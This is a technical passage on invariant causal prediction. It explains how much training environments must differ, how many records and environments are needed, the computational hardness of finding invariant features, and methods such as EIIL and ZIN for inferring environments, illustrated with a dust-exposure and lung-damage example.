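Environment labels help only if the environments differ in ways that reveal which features are non-causal. When two hospitals differed only in exposure to dust, a set containing an effect of lung damage passed the invariance test. IRM accepted a mixture of background features that happened to behave the same way in both training environments. More records from the same environments would not have corrected either mistake, so an analyst has to judge how the environments differ.

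### Measuring how much the environments differ

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* defines a separation parameter, γ (gamma), for linear Gaussian models. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, and only the relation of the spurious features to the rest changes. The calculation has three steps:

1. For fixed values of the invariant features, find the average of each spurious feature in each environment.
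2. For each spurious feature, subtract its lowest average from its highest, and keep the largest of these differences.
3. Square that difference, average it over all values of the invariant features, and take the square root.

In the dust example, let exposure X1 and the noise in lung damage Y each have variance 1 at two hospitals, North and South. The breathing test X2 = cY + V has scale c = 1 at North and c = 0.5 at South. Among patients with exposure X1, the average reading is X1 at North and 0.5 X1 at South. The difference, 0.5 X1, has a root mean square of 0.5, so γ = 0.5. If South's scale were c = −1 instead, γ would be 2.

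If both hospitals used the same scale, γ would be 0. Nothing else can differ in this model, so the two datasets would have the same distribution and the analyst would in effect have one environment. Exposure, the test reading and every mixture of the two would pass the invariance test, even with unlimited data.

Outside this model, γ = 0 is less conclusive. For example, γ is also 0 when hospitals differ only in how much exposure varies, yet ICP still identified exposure as a cause in that case.

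### Every direction has to vary

A large γ is not enough, because γ measures only the spurious feature that varies most. Suppose the hospitals also measure a blood marker, Z = bY + W, where the noise W has variance 1. North has c = 1 and b = 1, while South has c = 0.5 and b = 1.5, so both features vary and γ = 0.5. But the sum X2 + Z equals 2Y plus noise at both hospitals, so it looks invariant. A rule that predicts lung damage from this sum has a mean squared error of 0.4, compared with 1 for exposure. At a hospital with c = −1 and b = −1, the same rule would have an error of 6.8.

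An analyst who selects whole columns would notice the problem, because a regression on both readings gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.4 at North but 0.17 and 0.5 at South. The danger arises with methods that can mix features freely, such as neural networks. Such a method searches for an invariant subspace, meaning all the weighted sums of the invariant features, and has to rule out every mixture that includes spurious ones.

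To check this, take any weighted sum of the spurious features whose squared weights add up to 1. For each pair of environments, square the difference in how strongly the sum responds to Y, and add the squares. With the first two hospitals, equal weights on X2 and Z give a total of 0. Adding a third hospital, East, with c = b = 0.5, raises the smallest total any weights can give from 0 to 0.5.

If the smallest total is above zero, the data determine the invariant subspace, barring exact coincidences. With d features and a k-dimensional invariant subspace, this requires at least d − k + 1 environments, because each one after the first can expose only one new direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the same threshold for linear IRM, which needs more environments than environmental features. Fewer environments can be enough if the analyst knows more about the features, for example that each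 column is either entirely invariant or entirely spurious.

### How many records each environment must supply

When every spurious direction varies enough, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a critical number of records per environment,

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. The product k(d − k) is the number of parameters that specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The constant C depends on the noise and on the correlations between features. With fewer than half of n* records, every method has a large error in some cases. With more than twice n*, there is a method whose squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, though it may be too slow to run.

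For k = 2, d = 20 and three environments, γ = 0.5 gives 2 × 18 / (3 × 0.25) = 48 units of C per environment. Halving γ to 0.25 raises this to 192. Using six environments instead of three halves the number of records needed from each but leaves the total unchanged, while doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

These figures show how the formula scales, but they can't be used to plan a study with three hospitals, because exposing all 18 spurious directions takes 19 environments. For 19 environments, the formula gives 7.6 and 30.3 units, which an analyst can't convert into patients without knowing C. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that violations of invariance grow steadily with distance from the correct subspace.

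### What the experiments measured

The same paper tests these predictions on synthetic data. By default, the data has four environments and 20 features, four of which are invariant. Accuracy is the share of selected features that are truly invariant.

| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Records per environment from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
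| Number of invariant features from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

At γ = 0.1, the result was no better than choosing four of the 20 features at random. At γ = 0.6, four environments were enough, although the general condition requires 17. The methods only had to select columns, so they did not have to rule out mixtures.

The image experiments are harder to interpret. For coloured digits, the paper's stand-in for γ is the difference between training environments in how often colour mismatches the label. As this difference rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 54 to 76 per cent for ERM and from 61 to 84 per cent for IRM. But if two equally large environments differ by 0.8, colour matches the label in only 40 to 60 per cent of the pooled cases, so even ERM gains little from using colour. And IRM's lead at a difference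 of 0 can't come from comparing environments, because they were the same.

On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the "high diversity" setting lowers the strength of the spurious bias in the training data from 0.9 to 0. With this change, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68 to 84 per cent on Waterbirds and from 76 to 89 per cent on CelebA. This is evidence that less biased data help, but not that more varied environments do. The paper acknowledges that this measure of diversity differs from γ.

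It also proposes a check before using an invariance method. The analyst trains a network with ERM, calculates each learned feature's correlation with the label in every environment, finds the range of each feature's correlations, and takes the median range. A low median is a reason to collect data from more varied settings. But the median stays low if only a few features' correlations vary. A cause whose effect is stable can also raise it. For example, if the variance of dust exposure rises from 1 to 4, the correlation between exposure and lung damage can rise from 0.71 to 0.89 even though the effect of exposure is the same.

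### When two extra environments reveal the whole graph

A fixed number of environments can be enough for measured variables, however many there are. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that one base environment and two auxiliary ones can determine the entire causal graph. The equations can be nonlinear, but the noise must be Gaussian, and each auxiliary environment must change the variance of every noise source.

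A linear example shows how changes in variance can reveal causal direction. Suppose that at two hospitals, damage Y equals exposure X1 plus independent noise U. From the first hospital to the second, the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of U rises from 1 to 2. Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 at both hospitals, but regressing X1 on Y gives 1/2 at the first and 2/3 at the second. If the causal equations are the same at both hospitals, exposure must cause damage. If both variances had quadrupled, the coefficient of X1 on Y would have stayed at 1/2 and either direction would fit, so the two variances have to change by different factors.

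One auxiliary environment is enough in this linear case. With nonlinear equations, the curvature of the data's log density contains an extra term reflecting how the equations stretch and compress the noise. That term is the same in every environment, so subtracting each auxiliary environment's curvature from the base environment's removes it. With two auxiliary environments, this subtraction gives two differences to compare.

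Changes in averages don't help here. Suppose exposure is one unit higher on average at the second hospital, and nothing else changes. The reversed equation X1 = Y/2 + M still fits both hospitals if the average of M is half a unit higher at the second. ICP can use such a change because it assumes that the noise in Y stays the same, but Montagna's theorem allows every noise source to change.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* drops the Gaussian assumption by comparing slopes of the log density instead of its curvature. For a variable that causes none of the others, the ratio of the two differences depends only on that variable's own noise, so the ratio is independent of the other variables. The paper's algorithm finds such a variable, removes it and repeats the search.

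Both theorems make demanding assumptions:

- The graph has no cycles, and no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones.
- The equations are the same in every environment, and the values of the noise can be worked out from the data.
- Every noise source changes in both auxiliary environments.
- The data satisfy a form of faithfulness, and the changes don't cancel or line up by coincidence.

The 2026 paper also explicitly rules out selection bias. The requirement that every noise source must change conflicts with ICP, which needs the noise in Y to stay the same, so hospitals that suit one approach may be useless for the other. These theorems would not apply to North and South either, because the scale of the breathing test is part of an equation, and the noise in lung damage is the same at both. According to *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, the data can be used to detect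 that some noise source has not changed, but how much of the graph can still be identified in that case is an open question.

The tests so far use synthetic data. With two variables and 2,000 records per environment, Montagna's method usually recovered the correct direction. It found the causal order of up to 50 variables in linear models, but the nonlinear tests used at most five. The later algorithm handled 20 variables with 3,000 records per environment. Its normalised ordering error, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with 20. Four methods that don't compare environments did no better than a random order, which was expected because no single environment in these data can reveal the graph. The main experiments used Gaussian noise, so they don't test the paper's main advance.

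### Why other results ask for more environments

These theorems are consistent with the results that require more environments than spurious dimensions, because they assume that each column of the data is already a causal variable. IRM and the subspace methods take unknown mixtures of variables as input, such as pixels, and have to exclude every misleading combination.

A method that checks only whether a one-dimensional feature has the same relation to Y in every environment gets few equations from each one, sometimes only one. By contrast, the graph theorems use the joint distribution of all the variables, and each auxiliary environment changes every noise source at once.

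Montagna gives another reason why a few environments can be enough to find a causal graph, by comparing the task with nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown mixture. General results for ICA need a number of environments that grows with the number of sources, because ICA has to recover the mixing function everywhere. Finding a graph requires only knowing which variables affect which, and a single well-chosen point in the data can show that. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* qualifies this explanation by proving that, if the graph has no cycles, two auxiliary environments also determine the functions, up to a relabelling of each noise source's values. Fewer environments are therefore enough largely because the measured variables are assumed to form an acyclic graph, which pixels don't.

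### With a hidden common cause, too much can change

If a hidden variable affects both a feature and the outcome, changing every noise source can make the problem unsolvable. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study this for linear models with two environments. Their setting matches the earlier poverty example,

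X1 = H + D,
Y = X1 + H + U,

where H is unrecorded poverty and D is everything else that affects exposure. The effect of exposure on lung damage is 1.

Suppose the variance of H is 1 at two hospitals, while the variance of D is 1 at the first and 9 at the second. The variance of X1 then rises from 2 to 10, and its covariance with Y rises from 3 to 11. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives 8/8 = 1, the correct effect. If the variance of D instead stays at 1 and the variance of H rises from 1 to 4, the same calculation gives (9 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2, twice the correct effect. Kivva and colleagues show how to calculate and subtract the excess if D is not Gaussian, but the analyst has to know that the change was in H.

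Without that knowledge, two answers remain. Because H = X1 − D, the equation for Y can also be written as

Y = 2X1 − D + U.

In this version the effect is 2, D is the hidden common cause, and H is the rest of exposure. If D alone changed, the data would look the same as if the common cause in the second version had changed, so we can identify the right version if we know whether the common cause changed. If both H and D changed, both noise sources would change in either version, and this knowledge would not help. Nor would more hospitals of the same kind, because the rewriting works at each of them.

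The choice matters for prediction. As before, the rule "Y = X1" has a mean squared error of 2 whatever the variance of D. The rule "Y = 2X1" has the same error when D has variance 1, but its error rises to 10 when D has variance 9.

Kivva and colleagues also prove that two environments are enough to determine the effect if they differ only in how strongly the hidden variable affects the exposure, or only in how strongly it affects the outcome. These results require some of the noise to be non-Gaussian. In simulations, their estimates approached the true effect as the samples grew, while ordinary regression remained biased. With small samples, their estimates varied more than regression estimates.

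### When the answer exists but takes too long to find

Even if the environments differ enough, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. ICP tests every subset of the variables, and there are about a million subsets for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. The mixed-integer method of Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb avoids testing most subsets but still slows down rapidly as variables are added.

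*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can avoid this in general, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. In the proof, the algorithm is given the exact covariances for two environments, so there is no sampling error. It only has to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. Checking one proposed set takes two regressions, but deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard.

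The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)". Gu and colleagues convert any such formula into two covariance matrices, so that each choice of values that satisfies the formula corresponds to one invariant set. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would also solve 3SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. The conjecture that no such algorithm exists is known as P ≠ NP.

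The problem remains hard even when the data uniquely determine the best invariant predictor, an invariant set must satisfy ICP's stricter condition, and all the other sets differ clearly between environments. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables, fast methods can predict well even if they select some wrong variables, but Gu and colleagues show that fast methods can't generally achieve a similar approximation when the predictor must be invariant.

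This is a result about the worst case, and real hospitals need not resemble logical formulas. Gu and colleagues also offer a faster method that minimises

pooled prediction error + λ · Σ wj · |βj|,

where βj is the coefficient of variable j, and wj bounds how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes that variable. A setting determines how much computation goes into the weights. A cheap setting is enough if the variables have a suitably simple structure, and the most expensive one works under the same conditions as EILLS. If the method can identify the causal coefficients, raising λ moves the solution gradually from pooled least squares to them.

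*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues for a different barrier, the amount of computation needed to find the invariant feature. It starts with data in which Y depends on one hidden combination of a few features. Exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate number of records, but the paper assumes that no fast algorithm can do so from the same number. The paper then adds a spurious feature, W = μY + noise, with a different μ in each of two environments. The hidden combination is now the invariant feature, so a fast algorithm that could find the invariant feature from that many records would contradict the assumption.

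Nobody has proved that such a source exists. The assumption resembles the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but the paper does not claim that it follows directly from known results about that problem. A fast algorithm succeeds in a simpler version, where the covariances between the features and Y reveal the combination. The construction makes W easy to detect, since its covariance with Y changes between environments, so all the assumed difficulty lies in finding a predictive combination, not in telling it apart from a spurious feature. Gu and colleagues' result is therefore the stronger evidence that invariance itself is hard to find.

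In the paper's synthetic tests, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer records than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. With 20 features, four of them invariant, a computer can easily run this search because there are only 4,845 sets to compare. With 200 features, 20 of them invariant, there would be more than 10²⁷ sets.

Fast methods can work when each spurious feature can be detected on its own. In the first coin-toss process of Lin and colleagues, the environments differed only in how often X2 matched Y, so checking each feature separately is enough, and computation grows only linearly with the number of features. The same check would wrongly reject dust exposure if its variance differed between hospitals, because its correlation with lung damage would differ too.

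## Working without environment labels

Many datasets pool cases from several hospitals, years or cameras without recording the source of each case. As the two coin-toss processes showed, an analyst can't tell from pooled features and outcomes alone which features are causal, so without environment labels the analyst needs some other information or assumption.

| What replaces the labels | What has to be true |
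|---|---|
| The mistakes of a first model | The first model relies on the spurious features |
| A recorded variable such as time or place | It changes the spurious relations but has no link of its own to Y |
| The known mechanism of one variable | The analyst has its causes and probabilities right |
| A view on whether causal or spurious features predict Y better | The view is right in every environment |
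| Group labels for a few cases | They record the attribute that is spurious |
| Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect | That respect has no bearing on Y |

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which creates its own environments in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
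2. Keep that model fixed and split the training cases into two groups so that IRM's penalty for the model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with an invariance method, using the two groups as environments.

IRM's penalty is large when one group would benefit from more confident predictions and the other from less confident ones. More confidence helps on cases the reference model gets right and hurts on those it gets wrong, so the second step tends to put the correct predictions in one group and the errors in the other. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only a spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates the cases where this feature matches the label from those where it doesn't.

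The pooled coin-toss data show what follows. X1 matches Y in 75 per cent of cases and X2 in 85 per cent.

| Reference model predicts | Group | X1 matches Y | X2 matches Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | Model right | 75% | 100% |
| X2 | Model wrong | 75% | 0% |
| X1 | Model right | 100% | 85% |
| X1 | Model wrong | 0% | 85% |

The third step keeps X1 if the reference model predicts X2, because X1 then looks perfectly stable, and it keeps X2 if the reference model predicts X1. EIIL therefore discards whichever feature the reference model relied on, which is why it failed on MCOLOR, where ERM had learned the causal feature.

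When the reference model relies on the spurious feature, the inferred groups can be more useful than the real environments. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 80 per cent of cases in one real environment and 90 per cent in the other, a much smaller difference than the 100 and 0 per cent possible with inferred groups. This may be why EIIL slightly outperformed IRM there.

| Task | ERM | EIIL | Method with true labels |
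|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimises the highest loss among the groups. EIIL also used Group DRO for its third step on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect that a network learns easy features, such as background colour, early on. But to know when to stop training, an analyst needs a way to tell a useful reference model from a misleading one. On CivilComments, the researchers tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

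They also varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST to test when the reference model misleads EIIL. Colour mismatches the label in 15 per cent of the pooled training cases, so shape is the stronger feature when fewer than 15 per cent of labels are flipped. With more than 20 per cent flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10 and 20 per cent, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10 per cent, ERM did well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned shape and the inferred groups made shape look unstable. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level, but writing that model requires knowing which feature is spurious.

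Creager (2023) keeps this restriction in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, describing the approach as useful "insofar as standard training methods tend to learn such features".

### Learning the partition from time or place

Lin and colleagues followed their impossibility theorem with a method, ZIN, that uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the date or the coordinates of each case. A small network ρ(Z) assigns each case to one of K environments, or divides it between them. The method chooses features Φ(X) and a shared classifier to minimise

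prediction loss + λ · Σ over k of (loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a separate classifier fitted to environment k).

At the same time, it adjusts ρ to maximize the sum. If the features have the same relation to Y however Z divides the data, using separate classifiers brings no improvement, so the penalty is zero.

With unlimited data and cross-entropy loss, the penalty equals H(Y | Φ(X)) − H(Y | Φ(X), ρ(Z)), where H is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once the variables after the bar are known. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the data come from process one, where X1 is the cause, and the two environments are two years. If Z is the year, the values are as follows.

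| Features kept | Remaining uncertainty about Y | Penalty | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| X2 | 0.610 | 0.014 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0.63 | 1.13 |

ZIN keeps both features at λ = 10 but only X1 at λ = 50, dropping the other feature at about λ = 24. The theorem also sets an upper limit on λ, because a trained network only approximates the best classifier and λ magnifies its approximation error.

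### What the auxiliary variable must satisfy

Let Xv be the causal features. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly these features under two conditions:

- Z adds nothing about Y once the causal features are known: H(Y | Xv, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xv) for every partition ρ.
- Some partition exposes each spurious feature Xs: H(Y | Xs) − H(Y | Xs, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some ρ and some C > 0.

The proof also assumes that every feature adds some information about Y that the others lack, and that adding a feature can't cancel the penalty on a spurious one. Under assumptions like these, both conditions are also necessary. If Z adds information about Y, ZIN penalises causal features and can drop some of them. If no partition exposes a spurious feature, ZIN keeps it, because it improves prediction and incurs no penalty.

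The first condition holds if the causal features d-separate Z from Y. Z therefore cannot be an effect of Y, because nothing can block a direct arrow from Y to Z. Suppose Z is a later diagnosis that matches Y 90 per cent of the time in process one. When X1 = 1, Y equals 1 in 96 per cent of cases with Z = 1 but only 25 per cent of cases with Z = 0. X1 then looks unstable, even though its effect on Y never changes.

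Splitting the data by a direct cause of Y creates the same problem unless that cause is already among the features. If smoking damages the lungs, smokers have more damage than non-smokers with the same dust exposure, so splitting patients by smoking makes the effect of dust look unstable.

To avoid searching for Z, an analyst could let ρ depend on the features and the outcome, but this would allow ρ to put all cases with Y = 1 in one environment and all cases with Y = 0 in the other. The environment would then determine Y, so the penalty for any set of features would equal H(Y | Φ(X)). The objective would become (1 + λ) · H(Y | Φ(X)), and minimising it is the same as running ERM. A partition built from the features alone can also fail. In process one, splitting by X2 reduces the uncertainty about Y given X1 from 0.811 to 0.511 bits, so even the causal feature is penalised.

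Lin and colleagues say EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns each case to an environment individually. A violation means that at least one available partition is harmful, but others may be harmless. In the coin-toss table, splitting the cases by an X2 model's errors leaves X1 at 75 per cent in both groups. EIIL depends on its reference model to find such a split.

They checked the conditions with simulated data in which each case has two spatial coordinates and the spurious relation changes only along the second.

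| Information used for the partition | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | 16.8% |
| X | 26.0% |
| X and Y | 58.9% |

The result for X and Y is better than ERM's 16.6 per cent and close to EIIL's 58.7 per cent. Exact optimisation would have reproduced ERM, but the software, like EIIL, replaces the penalty with a simpler one based on slopes, which probably explains why their results are similar.

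### How well ZIN worked

In a second simulation, the spurious feature's relation to the label changed halfway through a period, and Z was time. Lin and colleagues tested each method in four new environments, where the spurious feature matched the label in 99.9, 80, 20 and 10 per cent of cases. The last four columns give each method's lowest accuracy across these environments.

| Spurious feature matches Y (first half, second half) | Causal feature matches Y | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true labels |
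|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9%, 80% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 99.9%, 70% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 99.9%, 80% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN stays within one percentage point of IRM in every row. EIIL improves from row to row as the spurious feature becomes stronger relative to the causal one. In the first row, the causal feature is stronger on average, and EIIL does worse than ERM. This fits the experiment with flipped labels.

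The conditions are harder to verify on real data. One task was to predict from CelebA photographs whether a person is smiling, using training data in which smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN received annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not the gender labels. Its worst-case accuracy with one annotation was 47.6 per cent, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5 per cent with four annotations and 67.3 per cent with seven. IRM reached 75.0 per cent with environments based on gender.

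Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using as much auxiliary information as possible, provided it satisfies the first condition. One of their seven annotations, "high cheekbones", may violate that condition because smiling lifts the cheeks. Accuracy rose anyway, so the benefit of added variety may outweigh the harm from a mild violation, but one dataset isn't enough to establish that.

Another task was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data, with training locations outside Africa and test locations in Africa.

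| Method | Test accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|
| ERM | 58.3% |
| ERM with climate as an extra feature | 54.8% |
| EIIL | 64.8% |
| ZIN, partition by climate | 62.5% |
| ZIN, partition by location | 66.1% |

Climate affects what grows in a place, so it carries information about the outcome and violates the first condition. Lin and colleagues give this as the reason for its lower score. Location may have the same problem, because it is correlated with climate. EIIL scores between the two versions of ZIN, but nobody could have predicted from the training data that its reference model would suit this task.

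These results are from 2022. The proofs cover selecting measured variables and undoing linear mixtures, but not features that a neural network learns from pixels. In the CelebA test, the researchers kept a pre-trained image network fixed.

### Creating an environment from one known mechanism

Sometimes an analyst knows exactly how one variable arose, for instance because somebody randomised it. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, use this knowledge to simulate an intervention. They resample the records as if the variable had followed a different rule, treat the original and resampled data as two environments, and apply invariant causal prediction (ICP).

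Suppose half of a factory's workers are young, and a lottery sends 80 per cent of the young workers and 20 per cent of the older ones to a dusty hall. Lung damage affects 10 per cent of young workers in the clean hall. Working in the dusty hall adds 20 percentage points to this risk, and being older adds 30. The analyst resamples the records so that only 20 per cent of the young workers are in the dusty hall. To do this, the analyst gives young workers in the dusty hall a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and those in the clean hall a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

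| Set tested | Group | Damage rate, original | Damage rate, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 35% | 29% |
| Hall | Dusty hall | 36% | 45% |
| Age | Young | 26% | 14% |
| Hall and age | Young, dusty hall | 30% | 30% |

Only hall and age together leave every rate unchanged, so ICP identifies both as causes. This result assumes the lottery worked as described. If managers had kept workers with weak lungs out of the dusty hall, the weights would not correspond to any real change in the rule.

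Resampling also uses up data. The statistical guarantee requires the resample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, which is only 100 for 10,000 records. The weights also must not vary too much. If the lottery had sent every young worker to the dusty hall, there would be no records of young workers in the clean one.

### Assuming which signal is stronger

Chen and colleagues object that auxiliary variables are often unavailable or expensive for graph data such as molecules, and that nobody can verify ZIN's conditions without more assumptions. They rely instead on their variation consistency assumption, which says that the same signal is stronger in every environment.

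GALA divides the training graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly. It then searches for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two sets. If the assistant relies on the spurious part, that part differs between the sets and the stable part does not.

GALA was tested on artificial graphs with three classes, where guessing scores 33 per cent. When the stable part had a strength of 0.7 and the spurious part 0.9, GALA scored 72.5 per cent and ERM 42.7. When those strengths were 0.8 and 0.6, GALA scored 84.3 per cent and ERM 77.3. GALA therefore worked whichever part was stronger. But no two of the four settings tested swap the same pair of strengths, such as 0.7 and 0.9 for 0.9 and 0.7, so the experiment doesn't cover the case where pooled data can't distinguish the stable part from the spurious one. On six drug datasets, GALA scored between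 0.8 and 3.8 points higher than ERM.

### A few group labels or counterfactual pairs

A small validation set with group labels can help choose between predictors when the pooled data cannot, but deciding which attribute to label takes knowledge of how the data arose. Suppose one predictor follows X1, another follows X2, and an annotator has recorded X2 for a few hundred validation cases. The analyst groups these cases by whether X2 matches Y. The X1 predictor is right about 75 per cent of the time in both groups, while the X2 predictor is always right in one and always wrong in the other, so the X1 predictor has the higher worst-group accuracy. If the annotator had recorded X1 instead, the X2 predictor would have had the higher worst-group accuracy, with 85 per cent in both groups.

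Lin and colleagues point out that some methods described as working without group labels use them to tune their settings. For example, Liu and colleagues' 2021 method gives extra weight to cases that a first ERM model predicts badly, but tunes its settings on a small set of cases with group labels.

Counterfactual pairs express the same knowledge without dividing the data into groups. The two inputs in each pair differ only in something that should not affect the prediction, such as the same digit in red and in green. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses a few such pairs to define a corrective gradient and combines it with ordinary training to reduce the model's reliance on the attribute that differs.

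For a linear predictor, each pair removes one direction along which predictions can vary. If two images have the same shape score but differ by 2 in colour, the predictor can give them equal predictions only if its weight on colour is zero. Removing several spurious attributes therefore takes several pairs that vary them in different ways.

Enforcing imperfect pairs exactly can remove the useful feature along with the spurious one. Suppose recolouring changes the colour score by 2 in two pairs, but also changes the shape score by 0.2 in one and by −0.2 in the other. For the predictor w1 · shape + w2 · colour to give the same output within each pair, its weights must satisfy 0.2w1 + 2w2 = 0 and −0.2w1 + 2w2 = 0, so both must be zero. *GRIT* (2025) addresses this problem and gives theoretical conditions under which a limited number of noisy pairs is enough for robustness.

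### What newer methods still require

Some recent methods again try to do without environment labels. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses pooled clinical data whose environments are unknown, because clinical records often lack reliable metadata. The impossibility theorem applies here, so the method can succeed only under assumptions that the pooled records can't confirm. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) also avoids labels, and accepts that nobody can recover the real environments without external information.

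*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) offers a partial check on constructed environments. The check takes the amount of information the environment carries about Y and subtracts the amount it carries about an ERM model's prediction of Y. A difference near zero suggests that the environment is related to Y only through the features, which resembles ZIN's first condition. But the difference can also be zero when a feature's relation to Y changes between environments. Suppose a feature matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 60 per cent in the other, with both labels equally common in each. The environment by itself then carries no information about Y or about a prediction based on that feature, so the difference is zero.

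All of these methods still need environments that reveal which features are spurious. Even with labelled environments, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* requires every spurious direction to change across at least some of them.

The requirement that the mechanism for Y stay fixed is easier to relax. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, let this mechanism vary between environments. They split the distribution of Y given the features into one component that doesn't depend on the environment and another that doesn't depend on Y. They can then estimate that distribution in a new environment, but they need labelled data from several known training environments and unlabelled features from the new one. They report better results than the other methods they tested, both on simulations and on measurements from a physical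 light tunnel.

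## Deciding whether to discard non-causal features

An analyst who knows which features are non-causal still has to decide whether to drop them. In the dust example, adding the breathing test X2 to exposure X1 helped at c = 1 and hurt at c = −1, so the decision depends on the shift set, which here is the set of values of c that later hospitals may have.

### The break-even point

For a predictor trained at c = 1 and used at a hospital with any other c, substituting the equations gives a mean squared error of

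0.25(1 − c)² + (1 − 0.5c)² + 0.25.

The error with the test included equals 1, the error of the causal predictor X1, at c = 0.38 and c = 2.62. Between those values, keeping the test gives a lower error, so the scale could shrink by 60 per cent or grow by 160 per cent and the analyst would still be better off using the test.

| c at the new hospital | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
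| −1 | 3.5 | 2.48 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.48 | 1 |

The third column shows that the test can also be kept at a reduced weight. If c always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the predictor 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2 has an error of at most 0.8. No linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over that range, because none has an error below 0.8 at c = 0.5.

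The decision also depends on whether the analyst cares about the average or the worst case. Suppose a fraction p of hospitals have the reversed scale and the rest have c = 1. The average error of 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 is then 0.5 + 3p, which is below 1 if fewer than one in six hospitals are reversed. With one in ten reversed, using the test improves predictions on average but makes them much worse for patients at the reversed hospitals.

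### When the causal predictor is the safest choice

The main theoretical argument for dropping non-causal features is a theorem about the worst case. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state it for linear models: if the shift set contains all interventions on variables other than Y, the causal coefficients minimise the largest mean squared error over the set. Statisticians call such a predictor minimax optimal. The theorem needs three conditions:

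- The features include all of Y's parents.
- Nothing acts on the mechanism for Y, including its noise.
- The interventions on the features can be arbitrarily strong.

The causal predictor differs from Y only by the noise U in Y's equation, so its error is the variance of U under every intervention. If an intervention sets all the features to random values, they carry no information about U, so no predictor can have an error below the variance of U under that intervention. Any other linear predictor does worse, because an intervention can set the features to values where its wrong coefficients make the error arbitrarily large.

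If Y and a feature share a hidden cause, this argument still holds as long as the distribution of that cause stays fixed. But the hidden cause makes the causal predictor harder to find, as in the earlier poverty example.

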